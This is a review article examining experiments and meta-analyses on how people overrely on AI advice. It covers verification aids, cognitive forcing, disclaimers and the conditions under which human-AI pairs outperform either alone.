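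People given passages were protected from ChatGPT's errors, mainly because they never saw its wrong verdicts. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, they scored only 5 points higher than people with no help, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 16 people per group. People given explanations scored 14 points lower than people with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which ones needed more care.

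The passages were also a slow and imperfect way to check a claim. Ten of them came to almost 1,900 words, which takes about eight minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so people must have skimmed. For nearly one claim in five, the passages lacked some of the evidence needed to settle it.

Si and colleagues showed one group ChatGPT's arguments both for and against each claim, and showed another group its explanation together with the passages. Both approaches reduced overreliance, but neither made people more accurate than the passages alone did.

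Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, made a similar comparison with shorter passages. They gave 162 online workers 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30 percent were wrong. One group judged the answers with the full article, another with the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third with a language model's explanation.

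The last two columns of the table are estimates calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

| Aid | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 41% |

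The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people with explanations caught far fewer errors. People with the paragraphs saved time and caught at least as many errors as people with the full article, but they rejected more correct answers. In an exploratory analysis, the choice of aid hardly affected accuracy on short facts such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations. A few paragraphs may also omit part of what a summary draws on.

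The explanations did poorly partly because of how the researchers produced them. Participants were told that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers had asked the model to justify the answer, though it still disputed some wrong answers. Participants thought they had an independent check when they often had an argument for the answer. A model asked to find errors might have helped them more.

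The simple rule leaves out the loss when people check a right answer and wrongly reject it. A fuller rule would subtract that expected loss. If an AI were wrong only 5 percent of the time and the rates in the table stayed the same, people would be right 84 percent of the time with the paragraphs and 90 percent with the full article, compared with 95 percent if they accepted every answer. Checking with the paragraphs would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 16 percent of the time. But people who knew that errors were rare might reject fewer answers, and outside an experiment they could look further before deciding.

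Irons and colleagues also left out articles for which people had not opened the aid. In the two groups with short aids, they left out articles for which people had opened it for fewer than four of the five answers. Their results therefore show how well these aids work when people use them, but in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants never opened a source.

### Who checks when the web is at hand

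Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let 199 people check a chatbot's answers however they liked. Participants answered six factual questions with four options each, and saw answers from a GPT-4.1 chatbot that was right half the time. A button next to the chatbot's answer opened a web search. They earned 10 pence for each right answer, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

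Most people either checked every time or never did. Excluding other chatbots and AI summaries, 82 people visited websites for all six questions, 63 for none and 54 for some. Participants visited an average of about two pages per question, including AI sources.

These visits did not make people measurably more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, and the chatbot gave the most common misleading answer in the search results, so checking was unlikely to reveal the error. For example, one question asked which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but a later study of elephants is better known. Checking might have helped much more on a question with one clear answer on the first page of results.

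Participants who consulted other AI systems more often were more accurate overall. But each participant was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted those systems more, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who seeks a second AI's opinion.

Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit websites. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people already had, but they measured it after the task. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in several errors would probably have reported less trust, so low trust may have led people to check, but checking may also have lowered their trust. Whether the chatbot's answer was right did not predict whether people checked it, which is unsurprising if they couldn't tell before checking.

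Not everyone uses a check, even when it takes only one click. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a health chatbot, which then gave them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. One group saw only an icon warning of possible errors, a second could click a button to find out if evidence supported the answer, a third had to click it before continuing, and a fourth had no such tool. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that nearly half of those with the optional button used it. The warning icon had no effect by itself, and only people who clicked a button came to trust the chatbot less.

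People who chose to click the optional button may have been more doubtful from the start, so it probably looks more effective than it was. The compulsory button avoids this problem. But the experiment measured how credible people found the chatbot, not whether they made better decisions. All the answers McVerry described were false, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked just as good.

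*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* reports an experiment that recorded what 77 people did as they used a chatbot with planted errors to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The trip advice contained 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices, that they could have checked online.

In the trip-planning task, people who kept many of the false details typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing the text. People who kept few of them did so one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the pasted text. In the summary and trip tasks, none of the behaviour patterns linked to high overreliance included scrolling slowly through the instructions or article at the start.

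The researchers interpret the copying as a sign of fast, automatic thinking, but it could equally be a way of saving effort. Participants had 15 minutes per task, which the researchers chose so that people would need the chatbot's help to finish. They received $25 whether or not they caught the errors. Some participants who kept many errors hesitated before asking the chatbot, then accepted its answer. Asking it again was a poor check because the researchers had instructed it to defend its false claims.

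### Effort, misplaced trust or habit

Two main explanations compete with the idea that people skip checks to save effort. One is misplaced trust, where people are willing to check but overestimate the AI's accuracy. The other is habit, where people accept a fluent answer automatically and never consider checking it.

The effects of pay are the best evidence for the effort account. In the maze experiments, a larger bonus reduced overreliance even though it gave people no new information about the AI. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, payment reduced how often people asked the AI and raised the share of correct answers. These effects are hard to explain if people never weigh effort against reward. They also rule out an extreme form of misplaced trust, because people who were certain that the AI was right would see nothing to gain from checking, however large the bonus. Shaw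 and Nave's incentives are weaker evidence because they came with feedback.

But effort can't be the whole explanation. Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a chatbot that wrote in a warm, enthusiastic tone with emojis. The tone had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer. Tone doesn't change the effort of checking or the loss from an error. It may have made the chatbot seem more reliable, or influenced people without their noticing.

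Experiments that gave people information about an AI's reliability provide good evidence that misplaced trust contributes to overreliance. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people resisted a chatbot more after learning that its earlier answers were wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people detect errors in three domains. These results are compatible with the effort account, because its rule includes the chance of an error. Someone can sensibly weigh the effort of checking against the benefit and still go wrong because they misjudge that chance.

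People who check all or none of a chatbot's answers may be acting out of habit, or they may be weighing the benefit of each check against the time it takes. The six questions in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues differed in difficulty but carried the same reward. A person who thought the chatbot equally likely to be wrong on each, and expected each check to take about as long, would have had equal reason to check each answer, and so would have checked all or none. The health chatbot result could also have either explanation. More than half the people ignored a button that would have taken seconds to use, but they had nothing to gain from using it.

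Whether people check may also depend on what others do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a network of users who influence one another. Checking fell sharply when users could see others relying on AI without checking, but nearly all users checked when they could see others doing so. Making checking easier did not reduce the simulated losses from overreliance. The simulation involved no real people, so it shows only what would happen if users copied each other in the way it assumes.

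An experiment could separate the three accounts by making a check clearly worthwhile. Suppose an AI is wrong on one question in five, each error costs the participant 50 cents, and clicking to check an answer reveals an error nine times in ten when there is one. Each click then saves the participant 9 cents on average and takes about three seconds, worth 1 cent at 12 dollars an hour. The researchers would first ask participants how often they expect the AI to be wrong. They would then tell a randomly chosen half of the participants the true error rate, and for some questions replace the click with a two-minute search, which takes 40 cents' worth of time.

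If effort explains overreliance, people who know the true error rate should check almost every time when it takes a click, and skip most of the long searches. If misplaced trust explains it, people who don't know the true rate should expect too few errors and click less, and telling them the rate should remove most of the difference. If habit explains it, many people should fail to click even though they know the error rate and have money at stake, and they should behave much the same when the check takes two minutes. A forced pause before people can accept the answer would be less informative, because it might interrupt a habit but would also reduce the time people save by accepting without a check.

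## Interventions that make people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing uses interface rules to make people think before they see or accept an AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where it includes checklists, a compulsory pause before a diagnosis, and asking the doctor to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues adapted it for decision aids because they suspected that people seldom weigh each suggestion and its explanation, and instead form a general opinion of the AI and use that to decide whether to follow its advice.

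Their meal experiment included three forms of forcing:

- Answer first: people chose without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image. The researchers hoped that people would form their own idea in the meantime.
- Ask: the suggestion stayed hidden until people clicked a button to see it.

A warning tells people that the AI can be wrong but, unlike forcing, lets them accept its answer at once. Verification aids, such as source links, make checking easier, but people can ignore them. Forcing doesn't make the answer easier to check, but it reduces the effort people save by accepting it without thought. Among the interventions that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, and features that made checking easier worked more reliably.

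### Fewer wrong answers accepted, but the same score

Buçinca and colleagues analysed the choices of 199 people, comparing the three forms of forcing with two designs that showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately. The table shows how people chose the ingredient to remove. The correct choice was the one highest in carbohydrates.

| What people had | Agreed with wrong advice | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct over all questions |
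|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 49% | 42% |
| Plain explanations | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of correct choices on meals the AI got wrong. But people without AI still did much better on those meals. Across all questions, cognitive forcing and plain explanations led to almost the same accuracy, well below the 75 percent the AI achieved on its own.

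Since a quarter of the questions came with wrong advice, these averages imply that forcing made people somewhat worse at using correct advice. When the AI was right, they chose correctly about 72 percent of the time with plain explanations and 67 percent with forcing. This 5-point loss on three quarters of the questions cancels most of the 19-point gain on the other quarter.

People also had to pick the best replacement for the ingredient they removed. When both choices are counted together, people agreed with wrong advice 30 percent of the time with plain explanations and 26 percent with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance. Forcing still raised the share of fully correct answers on questions with wrong advice from 3 to 9 percent, compared with 18 percent for people without AI.

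The experiment can't show which form of forcing works best. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forms, but they tested each on too few participants to detect a modest difference.

### Being more sceptical and choosing better

An intervention can reduce overreliance by making people more sceptical of everything the AI recommends, or by helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Only the second approach reduces what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

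Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI's help and at first accepts 80 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. One intervention lowers both rates to 60 percent. Another lowers the rate to 60 percent only for wrong answers. Rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, because there are only two options.

| Person | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score if the AI is right on 50 questions | Score if the AI is right on 80 questions |
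|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 80% | 50 | 68 |
| More sceptical | 60% | 60% | 50 | 56 |
| Better at choosing | 80% | 60% | 60 | 72 |

Both interventions reduce overreliance from 80 to 60 percent. With an AI that is right half the time, the extra scepticism leaves the score at 50, because the person rejects ten more wrong answers and ten more right ones. With the better AI, the same scepticism lowers the score by 12 points. Many experiments use an AI that is wrong half the time, so general scepticism can look harmless in them even though it would lower accuracy with a better system.

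The meal experiment falls between these two cases. Forcing people to think before accepting advice reduced their agreement with wrong advice more than it reduced their correct use of right advice, so they seem to have become somewhat more selective.

### Answering first and asking for advice

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested two of these forms separately. In their preregistered experiments, people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5 percent of the pairs. Participants were not told whether their answers were correct.

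In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice automatically for half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They asked for it on only 26.5 percent of those pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. Having to ask made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right and somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, though the gain could be due to chance. People followed advice more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure, so having to ask did not protect them on the pairs where they most wanted help.

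In the last experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the AI's advice on the screen from the start. For other pairs, they answered first and saw the advice only if it contradicted their answer. Answering first reduced overreliance on advice people had seen from 2.1 to 0.9 percent of all decisions.

However, this count leaves out people who made the same mistake as the AI on their own and so had no reason to reconsider. On the pairs the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer from the start ended up with it 28 percent of the time. People who answered first gave the same wrong answer unaided 26 percent of the time and switched to it another 12 percent, for a total of 38 percent. On the pairs the AI got right, their final answer was wrong 4 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people who saw the AI's answer from the start. Overall, people who answered first were right 93.2 percent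 of the time and the others 92.3 percent, but the difference could be due to chance.

Each person saw only three pairs with wrong advice in each condition, so the figures for wrong advice are uncertain. Still, measured overreliance fell by more than half even though people's final answers matched the AI's errors more often. An interface that also showed when people agreed with the AI might have different effects, since it would at least let them question the shared answer.

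### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three interventions on advice from GPT-4o. They recruited 400 people, each of whom answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered first, then saw prepared advice and answered again. One group saw the standard advice, and the other three saw one of these changes:

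- A disclaimer reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem.
- Highlighting in red or pink marked words to which the model had given a low probability as it wrote them.
- The advice withheld its answer. On the LSAT it argued for an option without naming it, and for the jars it left out the last step of the calculation.

The disclaimer is a warning, and withholding the answer is the clearest case of forcing. The advice on the LSAT questions was right half the time. The next table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. Its last column is the share of right advice people followed minus the share of wrong advice they followed, so a larger number means people were better at choosing which advice to follow.

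| LSAT advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Right minus wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56% | 34% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 14 points |
| With the answer withheld | 37% | 42% | 21 points |

Highlighting low-probability words and withholding the answer both significantly reduced overreliance. Both also seem to have increased underreliance, though those increases could be due to chance. No intervention measurably changed accuracy. The highlighting appears to have made people more sceptical without improving their choices much. This is plausible because a word can have a low probability simply because the model had several ways to phrase something, and participants did not know how the system had picked the words to highlight.

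Bo and colleagues conclude that only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance. They measured this by dividing the share of right advice people followed by the share of wrong advice they followed, and this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 with the disclaimer. But the ratio can also rise when people simply become more sceptical of all advice. If someone goes from following 60 percent of right advice and 50 percent of wrong advice to following 40 percent and 30 percent, the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.33.

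The last column of the table does not have this problem, and the disclaimer also does best there. But each percentage is based on only about 85 answers to two questions, and the disclaimer's effect was the only significant one among the 12 comparisons of the ratio across both tasks. Since general warnings have done little in other experiments, this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

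On the jars, withholding the final number cut overreliance from 85 to 57 percent but raised underreliance from 9 to 33 percent, counting any move towards the advice as reliance. People had to do the last sum themselves, and many may have decided that it wasn't worth the effort. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the number. The disclaimer and the highlighting had no clear effect on the same measure of reliance.

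Because even the group with standard advice answered first, the experiment shows only what each change adds to that form of forcing.

### Partial explanations

de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, describes a 2025 experiment with three colleagues on partial explanations. These leave out some of the AI's reasoning so that people have to work out the rest. The method reduced overreliance, but people engaged with it only when they felt able to reason through the problem alone. Otherwise they relied on the AI's suggestion. This fits the effort account, since completing an explanation of a problem one can't solve takes a lot of work and may achieve nothing.

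Making people think about an answer helps them little if they lack the knowledge to judge it, and these people are often the ones who turn to an AI. De Jong does not discuss whether partial explanations made people reject more correct advice, so it is unclear how much of their benefit came from better choices.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan before they produce a long piece of work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about such a plan would help people notice mistakes. Their 214 participants reviewed five plans and the drafts based on them, for tasks such as analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps.

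One group had to choose a step and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft. The researchers counted accepting work with a planted error as overreliance, and rejecting sound work as underreliance.

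| Questions about the plan | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Lowest of the four groups, but not significantly below the group with no questions | Lowest, but no significant differences |
| What would happen if a step changed | Highest, and significantly above the assumptions group | No significant differences |
| Both | No significant difference from any other group | No significant differences |

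In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, overreliance was lower with questions about assumptions than with questions about changing a step, but not significantly lower than with no questions. This only partly supports the paper's conclusion that assumption questions reduced overreliance most effectively. The difference between the two kinds of question may also come from how specific they were, since GPT-4o wrote the assumption questions separately for each step, whereas the questions about changing a step followed a general template.

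A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the first. It found that the odds of accurate feedback were 55 percent lower with assumption questions than with no questions. The cause may be a coding error, because the adjusted analysis exactly reverses the order of the four groups and also reverses the difference between tasks with and without planted errors. If the analysis did swap accurate and inaccurate feedback, assumption questions roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment gives little reason to prefer either kind of question to none.

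### Who benefits, and whether it lasts

Forcing people to think before they accept advice might help only those who enjoy thinking hard. Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the median score on a short questionnaire about need for cognition, the personality trait of enjoying mental effort. They conclude that forcing helped high scorers more than low scorers.

The evidence that forcing helps the high-scoring group more is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who chose the right ingredient to remove by similar amounts, from 8 to 29 percent in the high-scoring group and from 9 to 26 percent in the other. The gains differed more for fully correct answers, which also required the right replacement. These rose from 2 to 11 percent in the high-scoring group and from 3 to 6 percent in the other. Only the first of these two rises was significant, but that doesn't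 establish that the groups responded differently, and the researchers report no direct test of the difference.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but no more difficult to work with. They trusted the AI slightly less with forcing and were slightly less keen to use it often, though both differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues found that people handled wrong advice best with the designs they trusted and liked least. They interpret this as a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptability. But, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the lower trust may come partly from participants catching the AI's mistakes.

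People's preferences were also a poor guide to overreliance in the experiment on plans. They found the questions about changing a step more helpful, but the group that answered those questions had the highest overreliance.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving forcing for the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would spare people most of the effort, and they would doubt correct advice less often. But the system would need a way to estimate which of its answers are likely to be wrong. According to de Jong, adapting the amount of forcing to each person would require the system to assess people's competence and would take away some of their control over how they work.

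The effects may also fade. As de Jong points out, people who see the same prompt repeatedly may learn to answer it without thinking, just as they dismiss familiar warnings. Nearly all the evidence comes from short, single sessions. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered only four questions. At work, the delays would add up. A clerk who makes 100 decisions a day would lose 50 minutes to a 30-second wait before each one, and the employer could switch to a tool without the wait.

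## When a person and an AI together do better than either alone

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people picked the right ingredient 42 percent of the time without an AI and 57 percent of the time with an AI and cognitive forcing. The AI helped them, but it was right 75 percent of the time by itself, so if it could have been used alone, adding a person would have lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points.

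The rise from 42 to 57 percent is augmentation, a gain over what people manage alone. Complementary performance, also called synergy, means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. In the meal experiment, that would have required a score above 75 percent, which is what the AI scored alone.

### The condition for beating both

Imagine comparing the answer a person would give unaided with the AI's answer to the same question. Let m be the share of questions that only the AI gets right, and h the share that only the person gets right. On the remaining questions, both are right or both are wrong. Two rates then determine how well the pair does:

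- a is how often people accept the AI's right answer when their own is wrong.
- o is how often people accept the AI's wrong answer when their own is right.

These are the two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues in another form, since a equals RAIR and o equals 1 − RSR. Suppose that people keep the answers on which both are right, and that nobody finds the right answer when both are wrong. Then:

AI alone = share both get right + m

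Pair = share both get right + m × a + h × (1 − o)

If m is at least as large as h, the AI is at least as accurate as the person, so a pair that beats the AI also beats the person. Comparing the two lines shows when that happens:

h(1 − o) > m(1 − a)

Augmentation requires only that m × a exceed h × o. Here m × a is the share of questions on which the person avoids an AI error, and h × o is the share on which the person rejects a correct answer from the AI.

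The condition can also be written as (1 − o) ÷ (1 − a) > m ÷ h, which means that people have to reject wrong advice more than m ÷ h times as often as right advice. Someone who rejects right and wrong advice equally often can't beat an AI that is at least as accurate as they are. Making people more sceptical of everything such an AI recommends therefore can't produce complementary performance.

In the following example, a person who alone is right 70 percent of the time works with either a weaker or a stronger AI. In both cases, a is 80 percent and o is 40 percent.

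| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | 68% |
| Only the AI right (m) | 20% | 30% |
| Only the person right (h) | 10% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 10% | 0% |
| Person alone | 70% | 70% |
| AI alone | 80% | 98% |
| Person and AI together | 82% | 93.2% |

With the weaker AI, the person avoids errors on 6 percent of the questions (10 × 0.6) and replaces right answers with wrong ones on 4 percent (20 × 0.2), so the pair scores 2 points higher than the AI alone. With the stronger AI, the person avoids errors on only 1.2 percent and replaces right answers with wrong ones on 6 percent, so the pair scores 4.8 points lower than the AI alone.

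The person rejects wrong advice three times as often as right advice (60 against 20 percent). That is enough for the pair to outperform the weaker AI, which requires a ratio above 2, but not the stronger one, which requires a ratio above 15. Even someone who rejected every wrong answer from the stronger AI would have to accept more than 93 percent of its right ones. Yet the stronger AI raises the person's accuracy by 23 percentage points, compared with 12 for the weaker one. As an AI improves, augmentation can grow while complementary performance gets harder to achieve.

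The example assumes that people treat both AIs the same way, but they may not. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive general conditions for complementary performance, which depend on each side correcting the other's errors, and apply them to seven clinical case studies. They describe a "dominance trap", in which people correct a much stronger AI less. In the inequality, o would rise just as h shrinks. They also find that a pair can beat both its members despite automation bias, provided the person and the AI make different errors, which means a large h can make up for a high o.

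For h to be large, the person has to know something the AI doesn't. For instance, a formula that predicts whether someone will make their weekly trip to the cinema may not account for the fact that they have just broken a leg. In 2022, Donahue and colleagues proved a related limit, which *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) restates. In their model, complementary performance is impossible if the AI does at least as well as the person on every kind of case. It is also impossible if neither one's accuracy varies across kinds of case, because there is then no reason to follow the AI on some kinds and the person on others.

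### Averages from 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined how often human-AI pairs achieve complementary performance in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions or outcomes, so the analysis includes 370 effect sizes.

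The experiments measured performance on different scales, such as accuracy, error or ratings of quality. To combine them, the researchers converted each difference to Hedges' g:

g = (average of the pair − average of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

A small correction keeps g from being too large in small samples. If people average 70 percent alone and 75 percent with an AI, and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is about 0.5. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. But the same 5-point gain would give a g of about 1 if the standard deviation were 5 points, so g alone doesn't show how many more decisions were right.

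People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 percent interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better in each experiment, the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is slightly unfair to the pair because, when a person and an AI are about equally good, chance helps decide which one scores higher, and the higher score becomes the baseline.

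The results depended heavily on who was better alone:

| Better alone | Effect sizes | Pair against people alone (g) | Pair against the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | 0.73 | −0.53 |
| People | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The figures in the last row are equal because people alone did better than the AI alone in those experiments. As in the example with the weaker and stronger AI, a better AI was associated with more augmentation and less complementary performance.

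One reason is that people made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems. A person who ignores the AI gets their own usual score. When people outperform the AI, that score is the baseline, and they improve on it each time they are right to follow the AI's advice. When the AI is better, a person who ignores it scores below what the AI would have scored alone.

Another reason, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment in which Cabrera and colleagues kept the interface and the AI's accuracy (73 percent) the same across several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI. On pictures of birds, they scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. The AI added more points on the reviews, but only the bird result counts as complementary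 performance, because the combined score on the reviews was still below the AI's 73 percent.

These figures fit the suggestion. If the AI's errors and people's errors were unrelated, the AI would have been right and the person wrong on about 33 percent of the reviews and 14 percent of the birds. With the AI's help, people gained a net 14 of those 33 percentage points on the reviews, but 9 of the 14 on the birds.

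Results also differed significantly by type of task. When people chose between options or gave a number, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better (g = 0.19), though with only 34 effect sizes this gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work may suit pairs because it combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

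Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. In one, by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. Its assessments were right 93 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for therapists alone and 87 percent for the AI alone. In another, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI sorted the images for which its estimated confidence was higher than a person's, and people sorted the rest. Together they scored 84 percent, compared with 67 percent for people alone and 75 percent for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the edited summaries scored slightly lower than those people wrote alone (5.5 against 5.8 out of 7). Dividing the work in advance can help, but the benefit apparently depends on which parts go to the person and which to the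 AI.

### The same comparison for generative AI

The early experiments mostly used classifiers or simulated AIs. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the comparison in *AutoAnalysis* for generative AI (systems that produce text or images, such as chatbots). They included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis (g) | October 2026 update (g) |
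|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | 0.64, from 370 effect sizes | 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23, from 370 effect sizes | −0.35, from 171 effect sizes |

The pattern is the same, although chatbots can discuss a problem and most classifiers can't. In the earlier data, average complementary performance rose from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from the first half of 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues saw as a possible sign of progress. The update doesn't support the idea that generative AI has continued this trend, but the experiments in the two analyses differ too much to rule it out.

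The two averages in the update come from different sets of experiments. The comparison with people alone covers 451 experiments, but only 54 of them also measured the AI alone. Researchers may be more likely to measure the AI alone when they expect it to do well, which would make the pair look worse. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20. The update also accepts completion time as a measure of performance. A person using a chatbot can hardly be faster than the chatbot alone, so any completion times among the 171 results would lower the average without measuring decision quality.

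The update found more augmentation when the AI alone outperformed people alone than when people did better. Experiments that divided the work showed both more augmentation and more complementary performance, which adds support to the early hint from three experiments. Augmentation was also greater when the AI gave an explanation, and smaller among workers from online platforms than among other participants.

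Vaccaro and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. They tested one characteristic at a time and did not correct for the number of tests, so some differences may be due to chance. Experiments that divide the work between the person and the AI may also use different tasks from the others, or their researchers may have thought more carefully about how the two should cooperate.

AI agents did nearly all the work for the update. They searched for papers, screened 15,495 records by title and abstract, read the 2,403 that passed, and extracted the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes from the 420 that qualified. At each stage, the researchers checked 30 papers and a separate agent, built on another company's model, checked 30 more. That agent agreed with 90 percent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 percent of those on full texts, and found no errors in the extracted numbers.

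These checks are too small to rule out a fair number of mistakes, since finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in almost 10 percent of all papers. The checking agent may also make the same mistakes as the agents it checks, for example by misreading the same badly labelled table. All its disagreements about full texts involved papers it could not open, which suggests that access to papers may affect what the analysis includes. Random extraction mistakes would mostly make the averages less precise. A systematic mistake, such as often using the wrong group as the baseline, could shift them, but it would have to be large to make −0.35 positive.

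The update excludes experiments with simulated AIs, so the shortfall can't be due to researchers setting an AI to be wrong half the time. It also excludes preprints, which leaves out some of the newest work.

### Explanations and feedback

In most of the early experiments, participants never found out whether the AI had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* that this explained the poor results, because people can't learn when to trust an AI without finding out when it was wrong. They recorded which experimental conditions in the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis gave outcome feedback, meaning that participants learned the right answer. Only ten papers had any such conditions, and these contributed 98 of the 370 effect sizes. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 questions without practice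 or feedback.

The table shows their estimates of how the pair did against the better of the two, with 95 percent intervals.

| | Without outcome feedback (g) | With outcome feedback (g) |
|---|---|---|
| AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| AI gave no explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, the pair clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better, though the interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

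None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the conclusion rests on comparing experiments that may have differed in other ways. The researchers repeated the analysis, adjusting for each characteristic recorded in the 2024 analysis one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But one of these characteristics was whether the person or the AI was better alone, not by how much. Experiments with feedback may have used AIs whose accuracy was closer to people's, which makes complementary performance easier to achieve.

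Several of the results with both explanations and feedback came from Bansal and colleagues' experiments, which matched the AI's accuracy to people's in this way. Everyone in those experiments received feedback, and explanations did not raise accuracy. The positive average for explanations with feedback therefore doesn't mean that the explanations caused it.

That average is also based on little data, since only five papers combined explanations and feedback. The number of effect sizes is unclear because Berger and colleagues count 24 with both and 148 with explanations alone, while the 2024 analysis lists only 142 with explanations in total.

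The experiments by Jones and colleagues provide better evidence that feedback matters. People adjusted their reliance on a chatbot to its record when they learned the right answers, and hardly at all when they didn't. But the experiments did not test whether people with feedback could outperform the chatbot. An experiment that randomly varied both feedback and explanations, with an AI about as accurate as the participants, would answer the question much more directly than another average across studies.

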